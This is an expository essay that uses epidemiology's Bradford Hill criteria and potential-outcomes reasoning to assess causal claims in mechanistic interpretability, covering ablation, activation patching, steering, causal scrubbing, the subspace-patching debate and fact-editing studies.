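# Using epidemiology's causal criteria to judge mechanistic interpretability findings

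## Hill's nine viewpoints and what a circuit claim asserts

The Bradford Hill viewpoints, often called the Bradford Hill criteria, are nine considerations for judging whether an observed association is causal. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set them out for illnesses and their suspected causes in *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 lecture to the Royal Society of Medicine, and epidemiologists still teach and cite them. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, is the study of the internal workings of neural networks, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its researchers also make causal claims, typically that a small set of parts inside a network produces some piece of the network's behaviour. Few writers have explicitly applied Hill's list to such claims, so most of the correspondences between the two fields are inferences from what each has published,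 and no author has defended them.

### The problem Hill faced

By 1965, surveys had shown that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at twenty to thirty times the rate. An experiment would have shown whether smoking was the cause, but nobody could order thousands of people to smoke for decades. The surveys compared people who had chosen to smoke with people who had not, and some other difference between the groups could have been causing the cancer.

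Epidemiologists call such a feature a confounder. It is a common cause of the supposed cause and the effect, and it makes the two vary together even if neither acts on the other. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example with alcohol and tuberculosis. Suppose overcrowded housing leads people to drink and also makes them more likely to develop tuberculosis. Drinkers will then have more tuberculosis than non-drinkers, even if alcohol has no effect on the disease.

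The same paper explains potential outcomes, an account of causation that epidemiologists have increasingly adopted since Hill's day. The causal effect of smoking on one person is the difference between what happens when he smokes and what would have happened, all else equal, if he had not. Only one of these outcomes occurs, so nobody can measure the difference directly. Researchers instead compare a group of smokers with a group of non-smokers. The comparison gives the right answer only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the non-smokers would have had the smokers' death rate if they had smoked too, and a confounder violates this condition.

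Hill did not use this vocabulary. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, a later commentary, points out that he avoided defining a causal effect, though he seems to have had the counterfactual idea in mind. He said he had neither the wish nor the skill for a philosophical discussion. The question he called decisive was practical, namely whether changing some feature of the environment would change how often the illness occurs. His subject was preventive medicine. If clearing the dust from a workshop would stop the workers falling ill, the owner should clear it, and research into how dust harms the lungs could wait.

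### The nine viewpoints

Hill assumed the investigator already had a clear-cut association, too large to attribute to chance. He then listed what to consider before deciding that causation was the most likely explanation.

1. Strength: how much more common is the effect among the exposed? Non-smoking doctors died of lung cancer at a yearly rate of 0.07 per 1,000, and those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day at 2.27, a ratio of 32 to 1. Any hidden factor able to produce that ratio would be so closely tied to smoking that someone should have spotted it.
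2. Consistency: have different investigators found the association in different places and circumstances? A committee advising the US Surgeon General had found smoking linked to lung cancer in 29 studies that looked back from patients' histories and 7 that followed people forward.
3. Specificity: is the association confined to particular people and particular diseases? Among nickel refiners in South Wales between 1929 and 1938, sixteen men died of lung cancer where national rates predicted one, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses where they predicted a fraction of one. Deaths from everything else were about as expected.
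4. Temporality: did the supposed cause come first? A certain diet may bring on a slow disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat.
5. Biological gradient, also called dose-response: does more exposure go with more of the effect? Lung cancer deaths rose in a straight line with the number of cigarettes smoked per day.
6. Plausibility: does existing biological knowledge make the link believable? Hill thought this helpful but would not demand it. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous that a ship's passenger might blame his typhus on vermin.
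7. Coherence: does a causal reading avoid serious conflict with the known facts about the disease? Lung cancer had risen over the same generation as smoking, and the airway linings of smokers showed changes under the microscope.
8. Experiment: when someone removes the suspected cause, does the effect become rarer? Hill's examples were a workshop that cuts its dust and people who give up cigarettes.
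9. Analogy: has something similar already turned out to be a cause? Once doctors knew what the drug thalidomide and the rubella virus did to unborn children, they would rightly accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy.

Several of these are meant to help rule out a particular rival explanation. A confounder can't easily produce a very large ratio. Hill valued a clear gradient because it has a simple causal explanation, though Shimonovich and colleagues object that confounding can easily produce one too. Temporality guards against mistaking an effect for its cause, and agreement between different kinds of study makes it less likely that one flawed method produced the result. Hill said the whole list should help people decide whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". He also warned that none of the nine could settle the question of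 causation either way, and that none was indispensable. For instance, few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium fall ill with meningitis, so the association is weak, but the bacterium does cause the disease.

Later readers often ignored the warning. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* objects that teachers usually present the list as a checklist, without a method for deciding when to tick a box or what to conclude from the ticks.

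### Components, circuits and three ways to intervene

The developers of a neural network design its training process but not the procedures it learns, and they usually do not know what those procedures are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes finding them as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal.

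The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" can serve as an example throughout. The natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by present standards, gets this right. They measured its performance by the logit difference, the score the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

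GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This running record is the residual stream. The text then passes through a series of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and in each layer two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention heads, of which this model has 144, carry information between positions, so that a head working at the final "to" can look back and fetch something from "Mary". MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) process each position separately and consist of many simple units called neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the stream after layer ℓ as a sum, here slightly simplified:

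h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [ Attn(k) + MLP(k) ], for k = 1 to ℓ

where h(0) is the encoded input and the other terms are the outputs that each layer has added. The numbers that a component puts out on a given input are its activation. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can change one term and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

Heads and neurons are convenient units, but Sharkey and colleagues caution that a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore prefer to work with features, which are patterns of activation (usually directions in activation space) that correspond to a recognisable concept. "Component" can mean a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a feature.

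A circuit is a small set of connected components that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 attention heads in seven groups. In outline, one group detects that "John" has occurred before. A second, the S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John), sends the final position a signal that steers attention away from the repeated name. A third, the Name Mover Heads, then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

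Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero, an average, or a value from some other input, to see what the model loses. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components rely on an average level of input. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name belongs in that position but remove which name it is. When they ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance, a share called the circuit's faithfulness.

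Activation patching means copying a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a researcher also runs the model on the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, where the answer should be "John". She copies one head's activation from that run into the original one, and the model's preference swings from "Mary" towards "John". The head must then be carrying something that the model uses to choose. For a set of components S and a prompt x, the measured effect is

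effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where M is a score such as the logit difference. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call this an indirect effect, a term from the statistics of causal chains, because the component lies between the input and the output.

Patching can also show what kind of information a component passes on. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads that detect the repetition with activations from sentences with the repeated name in a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop. So these heads pass on the position of the repeated name, but very little about which name it is.

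Steering means adding a chosen direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the network's activations h, giving h + αv. In the example, a researcher might average the S-Inhibition Heads' output over sentences that repeat the first name, subtract the average over sentences that repeat the second, and use the difference as v while the model reads the Mary-and-John prompt. This should push the model away from "Mary", the first name, and more strongly as α increases. The dose is α in steering and the fraction of an activation that the researcher replaces in ablation.

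### Four claims that circuit papers run together

Researchers use these techniques to support quite different kinds of claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort these claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. For circuits, it helps to separate four claims. The first two match the lower two rungs, and the third and fourth divide up what lies beyond them. Joshi and colleagues do not adopt this division as a scheme, but their case studies suggest it.

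The weakest claim is that a component's activity is associated with the behaviour. The Name Mover Heads attend strongly to "Mary" in sentences where the model goes on to answer "Mary", which on its own is only an association. The success of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact out of a network's activations, is also an association. Confounding is as possible here as in the tuberculosis example. If the early heads that detect the second "John" sent their signal both to the heads that produce the answer and to a head that influences nothing, that last head's activity would predict the right answer very well.

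A second claim is that intervening on the component changes the behaviour. Ablating the idle head would show at once that it is idle, because when a researcher sets an activation by hand, whatever normally drives that activation no longer does. The missing potential outcome is also much less of an obstacle than in medicine, because the same prompt can go through the same network with and without the change, whereas no patient can both smoke and abstain. Joshi and colleagues more cautiously hold that such experiments support statements about average effects over the prompts tested, and that a statement about what would have happened on one particular input needs a model of what is held fixed. This requirement seems milder for a network, whose every step can be recomputed, than for a patient. It still matters because later heads may change their output when an earlier one is ablated, and the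 researcher has to decide whether to allow that.

The third claim is that the component or circuit is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a corrupted input. They report that, in practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Redundancy is often the reason. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. By the ablation test, the Name Movers are barely necessary, even though they do most of the copying in the undisturbed model.

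The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In the guide's example, the necessity test identifies a head, a neuron and the input words, while the sufficiency test identifies only the neuron, since nothing upstream matters once the neuron's output is right. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised network that sufficiency and necessity depend on different quantities, and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. If ten components each carry enough information to flip an answer, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating one leaves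 nine that can still do so.

The strongest claim is that the circuit is the mechanism the model ordinarily uses for this behaviour. Wang and colleagues show how this claim can fail by imagining a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the correct answer. Each circuit alone would have perfect faithfulness, but a paper that reported only one would miss half of the mechanism. They therefore tested their own circuit further by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether both still behaved alike. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore passes the sufficiency test fairly well but is still an incomplete account of what the model does. Steering has the same problem.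 Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests may mix several concepts or use a route that the model does not normally take.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Much of that figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of these are only conventional usage in the field. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured quantity to equal the causal quantity claimed. For example, a patching result identifies a circuit only if the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant. None of the ten papers they read had a section stating such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They found no such section in thirty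 further papers either, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. Because the ten papers were hand-picked, the audit shows that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

Hill's list was for getting from an association to a claim about what an intervention would do, which was his decisive question. He did not require a cause to be necessary or sufficient. Men who had never swept a chimney could get the scrotal cancer that was notorious among sweeps, and he thought most diseases had more than one cause. He included mechanism under plausibility and coherence, as supporting evidence that an investigator could do without.

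Experiment is eighth on that list, and Hill expected it to be available only "occasionally". An interpretability researcher starts with experiment, because she can ablate, patch or steer any component as often as she likes. She can directly test the question that Hill's readers had to approach through death rates. It is therefore unclear whether the other eight viewpoints are still needed. If they are, it must be mostly for judging the third and fourth claims, which go beyond anything Hill set out to judge.

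## Experiment: what ablation, patching and steering establish

Hill thought that an experiment, when one was possible, might provide the strongest support for a causal claim. Michael Höfler's *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls him the inventor of the randomised clinical trial, but Hill's examples of experiment were looser than a trial. Höfler reports that the epidemiologist Mervyn Susser took them to be about active change rather than research design. Ablation, patching and steering all count as experiments in that sense. They deal with confounding at least as well as a trial does, but they raise their own problem of identifying exactly what the researcher changed.

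### Why interventions escape confounding

In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins imagine a very large trial in which treatment is assigned by coin flip. Thirty percent of the treated patients die, compared with 60% of the untreated. If the trial's assistants had misread their instructions and treated the other group instead, the death rates for treated and untreated patients would have been the same, because the coin flips didn't depend on anything about the patients. Whatever makes some people more likely to die, including factors nobody has thought of, is on average equally common in both groups. The treatment and the outcome therefore have no common cause, and the difference in death rates is the effect of the treatment.

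A researcher who ablates an attention head on every prompt in her set doesn't need to randomize, because overwriting the activation already removes the influence of its usual causes. She doesn't need to randomize steering either, as long as she chooses the direction and strength without regard to what the model would otherwise have answered on each prompt.

The medical design closest to running one prompt with and without an intervention is a crossover experiment, in which one patient receives a treatment on one day but not on another. Hernán and Robins list three conditions under which this reveals the treatment's effect on that patient: the effect does not carry over to the next day, it does not vary with time, and the patient's untreated state does not vary with time. They consider the first condition implausible for the treatments they study. A network with fixed weights meets all three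 because each run starts afresh and the same input produces the same numbers.

This removes the difficulty that much of Hill's list was meant to address. Two of the remaining weaknesses are familiar from trials. The prompts may not represent the inputs that matter, and the score may measure the behaviour poorly. A third, more troublesome weakness is specific to overwriting activations, because the researcher has to replace what she removes with something else.

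### Three ways to remove a head

Suppose a head passes on a single number. It puts out 6 when the correct name came first in the sentence and 2 when it came second, and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. A later component subtracts 4 and uses the result as its score for the first name over the second. On the Mary-and-John prompt the head puts out 6, so the score is +2, in favour of "Mary". The effect of "removing" this head depends on the replacement:

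| Replacement | Value received | Score for "Mary" | Drop from +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 6 |
| Mean over all prompts | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Value from a random prompt | 6 or 2 | +2 or −2 | 0 or 4, on average 2 |
| Value from the prompt with the names swapped | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Zero ablation tests what happens if the head contributes nothing. In this example, the later component never receives 0 on a real sentence, and when it does receive 0, it favours "John" more strongly than it could on any real sentence. Most of the drop of 6 comes from this effect, and only part comes from the loss of information about Mary.

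Mean ablation tests what happens when the head contributes its usual amount but nothing specific to this prompt. The head also never produces the value 4. This causes no problem here because the later component only subtracts, but a component that responded differently to middling values could behave unexpectedly.

Resample ablation replaces the head's activation with its activation on another input from the same set, to test what happens when the head passes on information about an unrelated sentence. Each value is now one that the head really produces. In the last row of the table, the other input is chosen to have the opposite answer, which makes this the activation patching of the previous section. Its effect is twice that of mean ablation because the head now passes wrong information to the later component instead of none.

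The 0 and the 4 have real effects that no confounder produced, but they are off-distribution activations, internal states that the network would not reach on ordinary inputs. Hernán and Robins describe a similar problem in medicine. Someone may define a treatment precisely as a heart transplant by a surgeon with at least ten recent operations, but if no surgeon in the data has done more than nine, no patient in the data received that treatment.

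*The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online guide to judging circuit claims, makes the same distinctions using head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the Name Mover Heads. It gives the fall in logit difference as about 2.1 for zero ablation, 1.2 for mean ablation and 0.8 when the head's activations are replaced with those from name-swapped prompts. The guide gives no source for these figures, so they are best read as another illustration. Still, they show that no fixed rule converts one kind of result into another, since the swap has the smallest effect in the guide but the second largest in the table above. The guide advises stating the type of ablation as part of the claim, which seems right because "necessary under zero ablation" and "necessary under resample ablation" are different findings.

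### "Does water kill?"

Hernán's *Does Water Kill?* (2016) describes the general problem using the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to drinking water. Whether water kills is too vague a question to answer. Lundberg (2019) makes it more specific step by step in *Versions of Treatment*, slides for a reading group at Princeton. The question becomes whether a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump kills, if someone drinks it between 31 August and 10 September and does not start rehydration treatment when diarrhoea begins, compared with drinking only from other pumps. Hernán recommends adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

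"Removing head 9.9" must be specified in the same way, by stating what replaces its output, whether the replacement happens at every word or only at the last one, and whether the outputs of later heads can change as a result. Even "mean ablation" can be too vague. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar. An average over ordinary web text would also have removed the information that a name belongs in that position, and might have had a larger effect. Hernán and Robins describe a medical counterpart, in which two randomised trials have identical protocols and populations. In one, the most experienced surgeons operate on the riskiest patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are assigned to surgeons at random and many die. The results differ because the protocol allowed two different treatments, not because of confounding.

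The condition that fails here is called consistency, but it differs from Hill's criterion of the same name, which is agreement between different studies. In the potential-outcomes literature, consistency means that a patient who receives treatment *a* has the potential outcome defined for *a*, or Y = Y(a). *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that the patient's outcome must not depend on how the treatment is delivered. If every laboratory found that zero-ablating a head ruins an answer, the result would be consistent in Hill's sense. The potential-outcomes condition would still fail if "removing the head" covered several operations with different effects.

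Some theorists reject Hernán's demand. Judea Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, regards manipulations as convenient ways of investigating nature and holds that causal relations exist independently of them. Lundberg explains that, on this view, a vague causal question only means that the causal diagram is too coarse. The disagreement matters less for networks than for obesity, because a network's complete diagram is available down to each multiplication, and setting the 64 numbers that a head computes to given values is a precise operation by either standard. The claim becomes vague when a researcher describes that operation as "removing" a function.

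### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a method that relies on resampling throughout, and it tests a whole hypothesis about a circuit instead of one component. The researcher first writes down what each part of the model supposedly computes. Then, working backwards from the output, she replaces each component's activation with its activation on a different input, chosen so that the hypothesis treats the two as interchangeable. If the hypothesis is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, she may use their output from any sentence with the repeated name in the same position. For anything that the hypothesis calls unimportant, she may use any input at all. If the hypothesis is right, none of this should hurt the model much. The usual score is

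share of loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L is the model's average error and L_random is the error after someone shuffles which answer belongs to which output. Despite its name, the share can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

The method's developers prefer resampling to zeros and means for three reasons. Two of these are that zeros and means may lie outside the range of plausible activations, and that their effect on measured performance can be arbitrary. For example, a model that predicts a quantity might happen to give larger answers whenever an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on inputs where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, but improves performance on inputs where the model guesses too low.

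The remaining reason is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. The developers imagine a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but switches to M3 if M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero triggers the switch, so M2 looks unimportant. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input does not trigger the switch, and performance falls. The developers concede that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but backup components in real models work in much the same way.

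These are good reasons, but resampling can also be done in different ways. If four activations are unimportant under a hypothesis, their replacements can all come from one random input, or from two, or from four. The developers regard each choice as a reasonable experiment that tests a slightly different hypothesis. They don't sample everything separately, because the inputs to the model's later parts should keep some of their normal correlations. A hypothesis can also pass the test perfectly without explaining anything, for example by treating the whole model as one enormous lookup table.

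### A patch that opens a dormant route

Resampling keeps each activation realistic only if the researcher replaces the whole activation. Researchers often want to replace only one direction, because a single direction may carry the feature of interest. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can go wrong even if both activations come from ordinary inputs.

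They demonstrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which is x again. Plainly h₃ carries the signal. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ would have an effect but is always 0. To patch along a direction v of length one, the researcher moves the activation h along v until it matches the other run's activation h′ in that direction:

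h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Let x be 1 and let the other input be 5. Patching along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second patch also produces the correct output, but it does so without changing h₃. It uses the variation in h₁ to push h₂ to a value that no input produces, which sends the signal through a normally dormant route.

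Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They searched the layer-8 MLP block for a direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. This block lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Patching along the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on sentences not used in the search. After they removed the part of the direction that provably cannot affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. When they replaced the block's entire activation, which includes the direction, the logit difference rose by 8%. Many such misleading directions can exist because at least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random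 numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed that search procedure, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first argued that good directions fail the test too. They calculated that, for h₃ in the small network, patching only the part that can affect the output gives 1.8 instead of 5. This argument fails because the 1.8 comes from a vector shorter than one unit, and the patching formula requires length one. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling the vector would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes it, since the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. However, the illusory direction also passes the test, because a network with a single output number has only one direction that can affect it. The small network therefore can't validate the test, although it does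 illustrate the problem.

Their broader point, that a direction the model really uses may have a large inert part, is sounder. Activations vary with the inputs, and nothing confines this variation to directions that affect the output. They also object that the patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they call a failure to find anything. Patches in their own work routinely change the answer far more often, around 85% of the time in one study. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, and that three components that each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer.

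It is still disputed whether the direction existed before the patch. One possible description is that the MLP block contains two directions that both carry the names' positions and exactly cancel each other, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically equivalent to their own description, but find it implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. They grant that the choice between the descriptions is arbitrary in the small network. In the real network, the 8% result favours theirs, because it doesn't depend on the disputed test, and if the block's whole activation can be swapped without harming the answer, the block isn't contributing much to it.

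The risk of a misleading result grows as researchers place fewer limits on their search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) showed that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they place no limits on how they match activations to the algorithm's steps.

### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known conflict between two kinds of intervention concerns where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and notes the probability of "Seattle". She then adds random noise to the encoded words "The Space Needle", which wrecks the answer. Finally she restores the original activations at one place in the noised run and measures how much of the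 probability returns:

tracing effect = P(correct | noised subject, activations restored) − P(correct | noised subject)

In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Averaged over many facts, the effect of restoration was largest in MLP blocks in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks store the facts, and built an editing method, ROME, that inserts a new fact by changing the weights of one such block.

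Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing effects barely predicted how well edits worked, although ROME's success had looked like confirmation that tracing finds where a fact is stored. If tracing does find that place, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. They edited each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, at nine different layers. The rewrite score measured how far an edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation across facts between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

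These percentages exaggerate the conflict a little, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance is therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, and tracing had little left to predict. But the high scores are still evidence of a conflict, because editing worked even though many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that editors normally use. Hase and colleagues report that the result held for other editing methods, models and datasets.

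They also tried to reconcile the two methods by changing the editing task. In the version closest to tracing, they added noise to the subject, and the edit had to restore the correct answer. Tracing effects then predicted editing success to some extent, although the choice of layer still predicted it much better. This suggests that part of the conflict arose because the two experiments tested different things.

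Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for the rest. They show that a ROME-style edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction in the MLP block. When they constructed the matching direction for each edit in GPT2-XL and removed the part that cannot affect the block's output, the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway through a block, whether or not the block had anything to do with the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that the best edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as edits at the places identified by localisation.

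Hill's decisive question, applied to a layer of GPT-J, is whether changing the layer's weights would change the model's answer about the Space Needle. Editing tests this directly, and the answer is yes for almost any layer. By Hill's standard that could be enough, since someone who wants to correct a false fact needs nothing more. Tracing tests something else, the effect of restoring activations in a deliberately corrupted run. It was a mistake to expect tracing results to predict editing results, and also a mistake to treat a successful edit as proof of where the fact had been stored. A Londoner in 1854 could have avoided cholera by boiling water in the kitchen, even though the water had been contaminated elsewhere.

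Interpretability researchers often test with one intervention and then draw conclusions about another, or about how the model behaves without any intervention. Hill's workshop owner didn't face this difficulty, because clearing the dust was both the test and the remedy.

### Which claims a clean intervention supports

If a researcher avoids these traps by stating the replacement and the prompts and using realistic activations, and she finds a large effect, she has established that intervening on the component changes the behaviour. Her evidence for this causal claim is more secure than most epidemiologists can hope to get, but it covers only the conditions she tested. For instance, Joshi and colleagues caution that an intervention that makes a model refuse requests may not work against new attempts to get round the refusal.

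An ablation can show that a component is necessary given a particular replacement, and a restoring patch can show that it is sufficient given a particular corrupted run. Claims of necessity or sufficiency that omit these conditions go beyond the experiment. Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but if the dose is large enough to take the activations off-distribution, the effect may be weak evidence about ordinary runs.

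The claim that a circuit is the mechanism the model ordinarily uses also needs evidence from undisturbed runs. Besides the misleading direction in the MLP block, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that passed several checks a dormant route would have failed. Patching along this direction made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time and reduced the logit difference by 141%, similar to the 124% reduction from replacing the whole residual stream at that point. In ordinary runs, the direction clearly separates sentences in which the correct name comes first from those in which it comes second. The S-Inhibition Heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions.

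*The Neuroscience Lens* proposes a further test, which researchers rarely run. They could train the model until it can no longer do the Mary-and-John task, then check whether the Name Mover Heads have lost their ability to copy names. If the heads were unchanged, it would be harder to argue that their function was to copy names for this task.

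## Strength: why a large effect may mislead and a small one may hide a cause

Hill put strength first on his list because a hidden factor able to produce a ratio of 32 to 1 would have to be easy to notice. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors had published an exact form of this argument six years earlier. The argument concerns confounding, which an intervention on a network already removes, so interpretability researchers need another reason to rely on effect size. The usual reason is that a bigger effect marks a more important component, but this is often false.

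### How strong a confounder must be

The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that smokers' constitution, rather than their smoking, might explain their lung cancer. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied that the excess risk was too large for such an indirect association to explain. Leppälä (2023) gives a modern statement and proof of this argument in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*.

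The risk ratio, RR, is the risk of disease among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that a confounder Z, which each person either has or lacks, produces the whole association. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have Z, p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it, and r the factor by which Z multiplies the risk. Then

RR = (r·p₁ + 1 − p₁) / (r·p₀ + 1 − p₀)

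This can't exceed p₁/p₀, and it can't exceed r. To explain away a risk ratio of nine, Z must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and it must multiply the risk at least ninefold. (Cornfield proved only the first of these inequalities.)

If 10% of non-smokers have Z, at least 90% of smokers must have it. Even at 90%, a Z that multiplies the risk by 10 produces a ratio of only 4.8, and one that multiplies it by 100 produces 8.3. If more than one non-smoker in nine has Z, it cannot produce the observed ratio, however much it raises the risk, because the share of smokers with Z would have to exceed 100%.

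Leppälä also gives a sharper bound from Ding and VanderWeele, RR ≤ a·r/(a + r − 1), where a is p₁/p₀. For a confounder to explain a ratio of nine, at least one of a and r must reach 9 + √(9 × 8), or about 17.5. A confounder ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers would have to multiply the risk by 81.

The argument is much weaker for smaller ratios. Shimonovich and colleagues report that GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, treats a ratio between 2 and 5 as strong and raises the rating of non-randomised studies that find one. But a confounder can produce a ratio of 2 if a and r are both about 3.4, which is not hard to imagine.

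### Why the argument lapses under intervention

Now suppose the exposure is ablation and Z is a property of the prompt, such as which name comes first. The researcher runs every prompt both with and without the ablation, so p₁ equals p₀ and the formula gives exactly 1, whatever r is. A repeatable drop of half a percent can therefore be attributed to the ablation as securely as a drop of 90%.

A strong association may still rule out small biases as the sole explanation, a view that *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* attributes to the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland. But the biases of an ablation can be large. In the earlier example of a head that passes on a single number, zero ablation produced three times the drop that mean ablation did. The misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP block cut the logit difference by almost half, although replacing the whole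 block slightly raised it. A component that nearly every task needs will also have a large effect on the task under study. Cornfield could calculate how strong a rival explanation had to be, but nobody has a comparable bound for the side effects of an ablation.

### Strength depends on the other causes

Small effects are a more awkward problem, and Rothman's sufficient-component cause model explains why. Epidemiologists often draw the model as a set of pies. Each pie is a set of factors that together guarantee the outcome, but don't guarantee it if any one is missing. A disease can have several pies. The tuberculosis bacterium is necessary for tuberculosis because it is a slice of every pie, but every pie also has other slices.

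Shimonovich and colleagues give invented figures for alcohol, overcrowded housing and active tuberculosis:

| Housing | Risk without alcohol | Risk with alcohol | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not overcrowded | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Overcrowded | 70% | 90% | 1.3 |

In a town without overcrowding, drinkers are three times as likely to fall ill as non-drinkers. If half of each group lives in overcrowded housing, they are 1.7 times as likely, and if everyone does, 1.3 times. Alcohol could be damaging the immune system in the same way in all three towns. Its measured effect shrinks because more of the drinkers would have fallen ill anyway. The difference in risk also shrinks, from 40 percentage points to 20. Rothman and Greenland concluded that no measure of association is a fixed biological property, because each depends on how common the other causes are in the population.

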